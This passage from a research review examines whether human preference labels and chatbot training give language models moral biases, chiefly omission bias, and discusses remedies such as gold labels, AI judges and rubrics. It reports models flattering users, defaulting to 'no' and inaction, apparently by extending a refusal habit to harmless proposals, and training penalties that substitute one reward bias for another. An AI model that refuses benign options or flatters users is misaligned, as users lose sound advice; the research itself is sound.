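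Where groups of annotators do differ, pooling their labels hides the smaller group's preference. Suppose four fifths of annotators belong to a group that chooses answer A 70% of the time, and the rest belong to a group that chooses it 20% of the time. Overall, annotators choose A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that fits this rate exactly leads, in the ideal case with β = 0.1, to a chatbot that gives answer A 98% of the time, even to members of the smaller group, who usually reject it.

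Real reward models may hide disagreement even more. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that annotators disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about. This was true even when the researchers trained the models on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), models that predict the majority's preferences well also mispredict those of minority annotators.

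There is less evidence about the effects on moral questions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that reward models are overconfident on contested judgements because their training labels don't record the disagreement among annotators. But its experiments test only the distinction between hateful and merely offensive posts in a single dataset, and it presents the extension to reward models as a hypothesis. Each post also had only three annotators, so a lone dissenter may have misread the post rather than disagreed about it.

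Outsiders often lack the data to investigate these biases further. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) notes that researchers often release only the combined labels or leave out annotators' social characteristics. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis showing that major developers almost entirely stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

### Moral judgement is mostly missing

Most of these audits measure length, style and agreement, and none tests for omission bias or scope insensitivity. The closest evidence concerns personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the advice test that Yang and colleagues used. It tested eight language models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one post, the writer had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins. When the top comment found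 the writer at fault, the models took the writer's side in 42% of cases on average.

Cheng and colleagues also examined preference datasets and found that annotators favoured emotional validation and indirect language in answers to requests for personal advice. But the chosen and rejected answers did not differ in how readily they accepted the user's assumptions. This is better evidence that annotators like a gentle tone than that they like lenient moral verdicts. The forum's readers were harsher than the models, so if most annotators judge as those readers do, the models' leniency can't come simply from copying annotators' moral views.

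Flattery and omission bias can also favour opposite answers. Both favour a lenient answer if the neighbour who left the gate open asks a chatbot about his own conduct. But if the dog's owner asks, and obviously thinks the neighbour is as guilty as if he had opened it, flattery favours a stricter answer while omission bias still favours a lenient one.

The results on length and agreement can carry over to omission bias only if the dataset contains enough pairs in which one answer treats an omission more leniently than the other. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the preferences a dataset could measure and those its annotators express. If both answers to every question about a bystander are equally lenient, the labels contain no information about omission bias, however strong it is among the annotators. The familiar biases may also affect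 fewer comparisons in datasets of moral conversations. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons in general chatbot data but only 20% in PRISM, a dataset about values.

A moral bias affects preference data only if annotators express it when they choose between answers. Psychologists ask people how wrong an act was, while annotators usually decide which answer is better or more helpful. An annotator who blames someone only a little may still choose the stricter answer because it is clearer. *Feedback Forensics* found that votes in the general chatbot data did not noticeably favour answers that included ethical considerations or were less harmful, so moral content may have little influence on such choices.

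A reward model can learn labelers' shared biases from their labels, but the labels are not its only source of values. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten reward models score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favored words about individual achievement and freedom. The two groups also scored words about fairness, authority, care and loyalty differently.

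Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from both families on identical preference data. The difference between the families narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. Removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs, more than twice as many as HelpSteer3-Preference contains. In a comparison with a third model family, a gap remained even after 100,000 pairs. Preference labels can change a model's values, but a few thousand comparisons about omissions might change them only slightly. If the original model tended to excuse omissions, even unbiased labels might leave much of that tendency in place.

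Finally, the language model must produce both lenient and strict answers often enough for training to favour one kind, and lenient answers must receive a higher reward on average across all the questions. Annotators who excuse a neighbour in a case about a dog may still condemn a lifeguard who watches a child drown. A few overwhelming verdicts like that can outweigh many mild ones, as in the rice example.

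Researchers could test several of these conditions with altered answers. They could write a strict and a lenient answer about the neighbour, matched in length, tone and quality of reasoning, show the pair to annotators and reward models, and then repeat the comparison for a neighbour who opened the gate himself. A preference for leniency in both cases would suggest general forgiveness, while a stronger preference when he only left the gate open would suggest omission bias. To help separate omission bias from flattery, the neighbour could ask the question in half the conversations and the dog's owner in the other half.

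## Omission bias in language models

The most direct test of a moral bias in chatbots is *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025). Its four studies found that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Chatbot training seems to have caused this, but there are reasons to doubt that the models simply copied annotators' omission bias.

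### People and models on the same dilemmas

In the first study, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 22 dilemmas. The models were prompted either to give advice or to answer as a person would. Nine dilemmas set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. The other 13 set costs and benefits against moral rules, including questions about medically assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

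The models were more altruistic than people in the first kind of dilemma. In the second, they usually endorsed doing nothing, more than people did. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), a news article based partly on an interview with Maier, reports that this was true whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Human omission bias seems to be mainly a reluctance to cause harm directly, so the models' preference for inaction may be a different and more general bias.

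The second study compared the models with 474 people on reworded dilemmas. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. The third study compared the models with 491 people on everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. The models showed both biases again, but Dolan reports that the people showed neither.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the second bias with someone whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. A model may answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call. On the everyday dilemmas, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

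404 Media reports that on questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a hated job that benefits many people, human participants chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it did not. Some of this difference may reflect a preference for leaving things as they are rather than for inaction, since staying in a job still involves doing something.

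A rough calculation separates the models' altruism from their preference for inaction. Suppose altruism adds a to the log-odds of the altruistic option, while the preference for inaction adds i if that option requires no action and subtracts i if it does. Then

a + i = ln(0.9925/0.0075) ≈ 4.9

a − i = ln(0.5/0.5) = 0

Both a and i are therefore about 2.4. Without the preference for inaction, the models would choose the altruistic option about 92% of the time. The models matched people on questions that required action only because a strong preference for inaction cancelled an equally strong altruism. The exact values are uncertain because a small change in a percentage near 100 changes the log-odds a lot.

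### Preferring inaction or answering "no"

A researcher who asks only one kind of question can mistake a model's habit of answering "no" for a preference for inaction. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer four versions of a question about whether a patient should have surgery.

| Question | Favours surgery | Prefers inaction | Always answers "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital hasn't booked surgery. Do you book it? | Yes | No | No |
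| The hospital hasn't booked surgery. Do you leave it unbooked? | No | Yes | No |
| The hospital has booked surgery. Do you cancel it? | No | No | No |
| The hospital has booked surgery. Do you let it go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that prefers inaction and a model that always answers "no" give the same answers to questions about booking and cancelling. Their answers differ only on questions about leaving things alone.

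The habit of answering "no" would also make a chatbot's verdict on the neighbour depend on how the question is worded. "No" is the lenient answer if a user asks whether the neighbour is as much to blame as if he had opened the gate, but the strict answer if the user asks whether opening the gate would have been worse.

Models may show a similar tendency on non-moral questions. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts. Some questions offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while others asked for a yes or no. In English, GPT-4o chose the second option in 1,265 of 3,394 cases. When asked whether the first option was correct, it gave the equivalent answer, "no", 2,145 times.

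The models seem to have been rejecting whichever answer the question suggested. Braun concludes instead that they favour the word "no" whatever it means, but the counts better support the first explanation. When GPT-4o was asked whether it *disagreed* with the first option, answering "no" meant accepting that option. It answered "no" only 1,476 times, although it had originally chosen the option 2,129 times. The other four models also answered "no" to this question less often than their original choices implied. The same tendency could explain why a model rejects both leaving the call and staying on it. Braun found no consistent pattern in German or Polish, so the tendency may depend on the language.

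### Tests on later models

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for instructions, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. A model that answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in one version and lets the friend kill it in the other. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and two "yes" answers as action bias.

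A model with no bias towards inaction would sometimes answer "no" twice just because its answers vary. Suppose each answer independently favours killing the deer with probability p. The model then answers "no" twice with probability (1 − p) × p and "yes" twice with probability p × (1 − p). These probabilities are equal, so the difference between the two rates is a better sign of bias than either rate alone. The table gives both rates for five of the models.

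| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | −2.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | −2.8 |

The bias that Cheung and colleagues found in 2025 also appears in some later models, but not in Grok 4.3. None of the 13 models is among the strongest of late 2026. The rates also come from unusually difficult cases, because Lee and colleagues selected dilemmas on which a language model gave conflicting answers when playing different kinds of moral philosopher. In a random sample of all 657 dilemmas, these five models answered "no" twice 7.5% of the time on average, compared with 16.6% in the selected set.

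Every pair asks whether to intervene, so choosing inaction always means answering "no". The test therefore can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of answering "no". GPT-4o's result suggests the habit matters. An earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reported that GPT-4o was the only model without a tendency to answer "no" in the second study. GPT-4o also had the lowest rate of double "no" answers in Lee and colleagues' test.

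Larger models were less biased than smaller ones from the same family. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered "no" twice in 49.1% of pairs, compared with 11.0% for the 70-billion-parameter version. A more capable model should copy a consistent bias more faithfully, so if Meta trained both versions with similar human feedback, annotators' omission bias can't be the whole explanation. But Lee and colleagues point out that the two versions may also have differed in their training.

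Lee and colleagues also asked eight of the models to reason step by step before answering. The average rate of double "no" answers fell from 30.0% to 14.0%, while double "yes" answers rose from 6.2% to 14.3%. On average, the models were still inconsistent but no longer leaned towards inaction, although the smaller Llama model still leaned strongly that way and two Gemma models now leaned towards action. Even so, a bias that a few sentences of reasoning can remove or reverse looks more like a product of answering quickly than a moral principle the models learned from annotators.

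### Option labels

Researchers can avoid yes-or-no questions by offering labelled options, but the labels can introduce their own biases. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an experiment in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The original dataset always put intervening under one label and not intervening under the other, so a model that merely favoured "Case 1" would have seemed to have a moral view about intervention. With balanced labels, they found it hard to conclude that the models preferred either action or inaction.

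Replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" reversed almost all the apparent preferences of a small Llama 2 model. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B changed 20% of its answers. Across 16 versions of the prompt, it gave the same answer every time in only 12.61% of cases. This standard is strict, because one different answer among the 16 counts as a failure.

Llama 3.1's choices were more consistent when it had a clear preference. A change to the prompt altered its choice in 16% of cases on average when the two options differed only in whether people or pets would die, and in 70% when they differed only in the victims' gender. Irrelevant details can therefore decide a model's answer when its preference is weak.

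This sensitivity doesn't refute Cheung and colleagues' results. Dolan reports that the results held across several prompting methods, and random changes in answers would not consistently favour inaction. But the sensitivity means a test of omission bias has to vary the labels and their order as well as the story.

### Three versions of Llama 3.1

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. The first had only been pretrained to predict text. The second had been trained further as a chatbot. The third, Centaur, was trained on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed the preference for inaction and the tendency to answer "no".

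Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from chatbot training. The comparison supports this conclusion for Llama 3.1, but it doesn't show how much the example answers, preference labels and safety training each contributed. Maier told Dolan that companies cannot rely on people's ratings of answers to detect such biases, and should use methods from psychology to test models for inconsistency.

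Annotators may have had omission bias and rewarded answers that showed it. Or they may have preferred a chatbot that gives cautious advice, even if they themselves would have left the call to help the roommate. They may also have been following company guidelines that discouraged risky recommendations. Or the model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests and then extended the habit to harmless proposals. This habit would explain both biases, since it would make the model say "no" and advise against acting.

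The tendency to answer "no" is evidence that chatbot training can create a bias that people lack. Responses to the everyday dilemmas suggest the same about the preference for inaction, since the models showed it and the people did not. However, Cheung and colleagues' participants were not Llama's annotators, and a study of this size could miss a small bias in people that optimisation could have amplified. If each of the 491 people had answered a single question, the 95% confidence interval would have extended about 4 percentage points on either side of an even split.

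Centaur's lack of bias shows that training on human responses doesn't always produce a preference for inaction. But Centaur learned to predict what people choose, whereas a reward model learns which answers people like to receive, so preference labels could still be harmful.

The pretrained version may have had a hidden tendency that appeared only once it learned to answer questions. It might also have answered nearly at random, which would look like an absence of bias. Research on other biases makes a hidden tendency plausible. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained to follow instructions showed stronger biases in decisions and reasoning, so that training seemed to be responsible. But a later experiment, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), found that pretraining influenced these biases more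 than finetuning did.

In the later experiment, researchers trained versions of two pretrained models, OLMo and T5, on either the model's own usual instruction data or the other's. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. One of these biases was a tendency to let the believability of a conclusion affect judgements of an argument's validity. Both models scored close to zero on it before instruction training. Afterwards, most versions of T5 showed the bias and most versions of OLMo showed its opposite, whichever data they were trained on. So when a pretrained model scores near zero on a bias that appears later, the later training data isn't necessarily the source. However, the groups of models with the same pretraining were only loosely distinct, and the experiment did not include training on human preferences.

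### Measuring the labels and the model together

None of these studies measured omission bias in a group of annotators and then in a model trained on those annotators' labels. Lee and colleagues suggest studying how the bias changes during training, but they tested only finished models.

Researchers could have annotators judge matched stories about acts and omissions, then divide the annotators into a more biased and a less biased group. Both groups would compare the same pairs of chatbot answers under the same guidelines. The researchers would then train separate chatbots on each group's labels, starting from the same model. They could include examples of refusals in the training of only half the chatbots. Each version would need several training runs, because Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

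The tests should include all four forms of the surgery question and questions about blame, like the one about the neighbour. They should also check whether a model's actions match its stated judgements. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) reports that OLMo-3 took an action it had judged wrong in about 19% of selected scenarios when under pressure to do so, and in about 10% when the researchers removed the pressure. The difference was barely distinguishable from chance.

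If annotators' omission bias is the cause, chatbots trained on the more biased group's labels should excuse omissions more, with or without the refusal examples. If a habit of refusal is the cause, the chatbots trained on refusals should say "no" and favour inaction more, whichever group supplied the labels. If neither change makes a difference but all the chatbots are biased, the researchers should look next at the guidelines and the original model.

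## Ways to correct a bias that every annotator shares

If all the annotators share a bias, a developer can't use their labels alone to estimate it and subtract it, because the same labels fit many different combinations of values and mistakes. The remedies that researchers have proposed all add information from another source, so their success depends heavily on who supplies that information and whether those people share the bias.

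### Why labels do not separate values from mistakes

Suppose an annotator rates the neighbour's blame at 80 if he opens the gate and at 60 if he leaves it open. Each explanation in the table produces these ratings.

| Explanation | Blame for opening the gate, on the annotator's values | Blame for leaving it open | How the annotator arrives at the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values omissions less | 80 | 60 | Reports both accurately |
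| Values them equally but errs | 80 | 80 | Takes off 20 for the omission |
| Has the opposite values | 20 | 40 | Subtracts each from 100 |
| Has no view | None | None | Writes 80 for acts and 60 for omissions |

A chatbot meant to reflect this annotator's values should be lenient about omissions if the first explanation is true and strict if the second is. Collecting more ratings of the same kind doesn't help determine which explanation is true, since all four predict those ratings equally well.

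*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It divides a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all their biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour. Even complete knowledge of what someone would do therefore rules out no reward function. A machine also can't guarantee a low loss, since whatever it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

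When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring what people want from what they do. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that people always do exactly what they want and never make mistakes. Another is that they want the opposite and always choose the worst option. Reversing both a person's values and the way those values lead to choices barely changes the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its opposite.

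A realistic account of human mistakes would be much longer. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include how large this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and who is most susceptible. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of their case with examples and present it as a conjecture, not a theorem.

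People still judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions (beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable) that observation alone can't provide. These assumptions easily rule out an annotator with the opposite values. They help less in deciding whether an annotator values omissions less or is making a mistake, because Baron and Kamm disagree on that question.

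Christiano reaches a similar conclusion by considering the easiest version of the problem. Suppose a machine had unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and had to use the table to work out roughly what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers even this version wide open. A perfectly accurate model of a person can only imitate that person, mistakes included, so better predictions don't solve the problem. To do better than the person, the machine needs a model of human mistakes that specifies which behaviour to discard. Simple models of mistakes have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts they would be good enough for designing a city.

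Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. Suppose a user mistakes a fifth of failures for successes. An option that really succeeds half the time will seem to succeed 60% of the time:

0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6

This user behaves just like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer that sees only the choices cannot tell the two users apart, however long it watches.

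An observer may do better by intervening to make an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will then abandon the option, but a user with strong confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against existing beliefs, will keep choosing it. This test works because confirmation bias grows with the user's confidence, and it can fail if the distortion is fixed. A habit of taking off 20 points for every omission resembles a fixed distortion, although the proof is about learning from results, not moral judgement.

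### Gold labels

The most direct remedy is to obtain gold labels for a small part of the dataset. Suppose annotators have rated 10,000 stories about omissions, with a mean blame of 60. The developer also has gold labels for 100 of these stories. On those 100, the annotators' mean is 61 and the gold mean is 79. The corrected mean for the whole set is

60 + (79 − 61) = 78

If the differences between 100 gold labels and the ordinary labels for the same items have a standard deviation of 20 points, a correction of 18 points has a standard error of only 2. That is precise enough to detect the bias, which averaging even a million ordinary labels would not reveal because every annotator shares it.

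Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea to model training. Earlier methods removed the bias completely, but the noise in the small trusted set then limited their accuracy, however many cheap labels they used. ABC-Align accepts some bias when this reduces the total error. If cheap labels are practically unlimited, the best weight for the correction is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

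B is the size of the bias in the cheap labels, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance of the trusted signal that the cheap labels can't account for. With S = 4 and n = 100, a bias of 1 gives a weight of 0.96, which removes nearly all of the bias. A bias of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.2, because most of the correction would be noise. The method estimates a suitable weight during training.

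One test kept the human preferences for 5% of a dataset and used cheap labels from small AI models for the rest. The last three columns of the table show how accurately the resulting reward models predicted human preferences on new pairs.

| Source of cheap labels | Agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
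| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| Untrained scorer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

The AI models disagreed with people mostly about style, such as wordiness and formatting, so this tested systematic bias as well as noise. Simply pooling the labels made results worse when the AI labels were poor, while ABC-Align always improved on the human labels alone. The gain from the untrained scorer is puzzling, since its labels agreed with people only as often as random guesses would.

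This experiment treated the human labels as correct, so if the people who supplied them had omission bias, the method would have corrected the AI labels towards it. To correct the annotators themselves, a developer would need gold labels from different judges, perhaps people who had compared both gate cases and heard arguments from each side. The mathematics would work equally well with labels from Baron or Kamm, but the results would differ. Baron's labels would raise the blame for many omissions, while Kamm's would preserve more of the difference in blame between acts and omissions.

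The developer would also have to look for omissions deliberately. If one comparison in a thousand concerns an omission, a random sample of 5,000 trusted labels will include about five such comparisons. But the theory behind ABC-Align assumes that the trusted and cheap labels cover the same mix of questions, so a trusted set with a larger share of omissions would need adjustment.

### An AI judge of bias

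Instead of relabelling the data, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model estimate the probability D that an annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then add a reliability factor w to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(r_A − r_B)))

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The developer chooses k, which controls how sharply suspicion reduces a choice's influence, and θ, which controls the point at which this happens. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 has a reliability of 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 has a reliability of 0.05.

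Suppose three quarters of annotators choose a biased answer over a sound one. Ordinary training would score the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the judge sets D at 0.8 for the biased choices and 0.2 for the others, the sound answer instead scores about 2.6 higher. But if the judge shares the annotators' bias and swaps these probabilities, the biased answer scores about 4.9 higher, a larger error than ordinary training makes.

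Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke mistakes. In one famous example, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination. Most judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased answer, by default three times out of four. Models trained with the method chose the sound answer significantly more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

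The method relied on these questions having correct answers. The judge was consistently wrong about some kinds of bias, so the researchers used 20 checked examples of each kind to decide whether to reverse its verdicts. They also used correct answers to choose k and θ. A developer applying the method to omission bias would therefore need at least a few gold labels, and someone would have to decide what they should be.

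An AI judge may also have the bias. Cheung and colleagues found that the chatbots they tested preferred inaction more than people did. Christian and colleagues found that the differences in values between reward models were already present in the word probabilities of the language models they were built on. A judge built on the same base model as the chatbot it evaluates may therefore approve of the chatbot's mistakes.

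### Asking what other people will answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another remedy, which needs no gold labels. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is the state's largest city, and 65% of people answer yes. On average, people predict that 75% will answer yes.

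| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 75% | −10 |
| No | 35% | 25% | +10 |

The surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct because Pennsylvania's capital is Harrisburg. People who don't know this have no reason to expect much disagreement. People who do know it realise that many others will be fooled, so they also predict a lot of "yes" answers. The actual share of "no" votes is therefore higher than the average prediction.

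The outside information here is the informed minority's knowledge of the mistake everyone else makes. If nobody knew that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, the method would choose Philadelphia. The minority must also be right. If 10% of people believed that the Moon landings were fake, but everyone, including them, predicted that only 5% would say so, "fake" would be the surprisingly popular answer.

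Suppose 65% of annotators say that opening the gate would have been worse than leaving it open, and the rest say that the two are equally bad. If the average prediction for "worse" is 75%, the method chooses "equally bad". But if those who answer "worse" predict 75% and the others predict 30%, the average prediction falls to 59%, and the method chooses "worse". The annotators' moral views are the same in both cases, and only their guesses about other people differ. The minority may have noticed a mistake that the majority makes, as Baron would say, or they may just know that their view is unusual. We can't look up which is true, as we could look up the capital on a map.

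### Changing the question

Asking a different question can sometimes avoid a bias. Football fans, for example, made unbiased predictions when they estimated the margin of victory. For omission bias, a developer could ask annotators for quantities, as the vaccination experiment did. The reluctant participants accepted a risk from the vaccine only about half as large as the risk from the disease, so in effect they counted a death from the vaccine as about twice as bad as a death from the disease. A developer who knows this ratio can remove its effect from the data with simple arithmetic, but can't tell from the participants' answers whether the ratio is a mistake.

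Changing the question is more promising for scope insensitivity, an error few people would defend. Annotators could compare two plans and state how many more families the worse one would have to help to match the better one, which makes the numbers hard to overlook. For framing, the developer could show each annotator both descriptions, which at least reveals who changes their mind.

A new question may also create a new preference instead of uncovering a truer one. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies research on choice blindness to RLHF. In the original experiments, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. People may hold moral views more firmly than preferences between strangers' faces, but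 the result is a reason to be careful about assuming that any one way of asking reveals what annotators really value.

Asking annotators for their reasons doesn't seem to remove a preference for inaction. *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* used the CNI model to separate the effects of reflection on responses to moral dilemmas. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that reflection made people more sensitive to moral norms but didn't change their sensitivity to consequences or their preference for action or inaction. If annotators are lenient towards omissions because of a norm against doing harm, writing down their reasons could even make them more lenient.

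### Discussion

Annotators could discuss a case before rating it, to learn from one another's arguments. *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) reports two experiments, one face to face and one online, in which small groups had to reach agreement about moral dilemmas. In many of the dilemmas, someone broke a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. Groups found this more acceptable than individuals did.

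The participants' judgements moved back when they answered alone again after the discussion. Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), which reproduces the published paper's main points, reports that people were less stressed after judging the dilemmas in groups. The groups may have accepted more harm because sharing the decision made it less upsetting, not because anyone offered a better argument.

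The other results are mixed. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* also used the CNI model and found that groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but no different in their sensitivity to norms or their general reluctance to act. Baron and Goodwin doubt that the model measures a general preference for action or inaction well, so the finding about reluctance to act is weak evidence. Germar's *Compromising on Moral Issues* describes two studies with preregistered hypotheses, in which people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. The groups did not shift towards the greater good. They tended to rate both options as more acceptable and less obligatory, which looks like a compromise. They also moved towards the view most of their members already held, and this time the discussion changed people's later individual judgements.

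Discussion can spread a bias if it moves groups towards their own majority view. Suppose 65% of annotators are lenient about omissions and the developer divides them at random into groups of five. About 76% of the groups will have a lenient majority. If every member adopts the majority's view, the share of lenient annotators also rises to about 76%. The five labels from each group also stop being independent, so they give no more information than one label.

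None of these experiments compared matched acts and omissions. Their results don't easily apply to the gate, because greater sensitivity to consequences makes no difference when the consequences are the same. The best evidence that an argument can reduce omission bias is still Baron's experiment with the Golden Rule, where the researcher supplied the argument. A developer could also supply arguments to annotators, but whoever chose them would have a lot of influence over the labels.

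Language models also change their judgements in groups, though apparently for different reasons. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models alone and in discussions between two or three. When a dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, all six rated the harm more acceptable in a group. People in groups pay more attention to outcomes, whereas the models either gave less weight to norms or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. A panel of AI judges would therefore shift judgements in its own way and couldn't simply replace a human discussion.

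### Written principles and rubrics

A developer can also write down what a model should value, instead of inferring everything from labels. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses in training its Claude models. It mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Written reasons don't guarantee good values, but outsiders can read and criticise them, whereas a reward model that excuses omissions contains no stated reasons to examine.

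*From Constitutions to Control* turns Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving overly harsh feedback. A language model scores each answer on the items, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments used 89 items that varied enough to be useful. The starting weights came from the choices of three AI models guided by the constitution.

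Gemma's preference for sycophancy showed up as a positive weight on the sycophancy item, while the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the researchers could see the weight, they could replace it with a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a piece of writing then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of writing absent from the training. The researchers also tried fixing the sign of each weight in advance, so that a behaviour they considered undesirable could never earn a reward, regardless of the labels.

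Another experiment tested something closer to a bias that every annotator shares. The researchers altered preference labels to favour jobs that matched gender stereotypes. Chatbots trained with ordinary reward models recommended stereotypical jobs more often as the labels became more biased, but the recommendations changed little with rubric-based rewards. The rubric had an item for treating people differently because of their gender, but none for whether a job suits a particular gender, so the reward model had hardly any way to learn the stereotype.

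This is encouraging because it shows that a developer can block a one-sided bias without correcting any labels. But the researchers already knew that the stereotype was unwanted. A similar item for omission bias could compare a chatbot's verdict on the neighbour with its verdict on the same story in which he opens the gate. Baron would want to penalize any difference in blame, while Kamm would want to keep the difference in some cases. When the researchers fixed the signs of the weights, they left the items for liberal and conservative arguments free. An item on omissions should arguably be left free too.

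The rubric's scores also depend on the model that applies it. A grader with omission bias might mark a strict verdict on the neighbour as too harsh. The bias would then enter the reward through an item that seems unrelated to omissions.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because suppressing one bias redirects the optimisation towards another.

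Correcting one bias can introduce another because the features of an answer are connected. For example, a model trained to be brief may drop caveats and so sound more certain. A common way to remove a bias is to estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature in a fixed collection of answers, then subtract that dependence. A developer who checks the same collection will find the bias gone, because the subtraction was designed to remove it there. But training produces new answers, in which the features may combine differently.

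Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it. The developer has to examine the model's answers after optimisation and track several features at once. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported the evidence needed to show success.

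The same thing could happen with omission bias. Suppose a chatbot puts the neighbour's blame at 80 for opening the gate and 60 for leaving it open, and the developer penalises the difference. Training could raise the 60 to 80, or lower the 80 to 60 and make the chatbot more forgiving of people who deliberately cause harm. The difference disappears either way, so a developer who measured only the difference would count both as successes.

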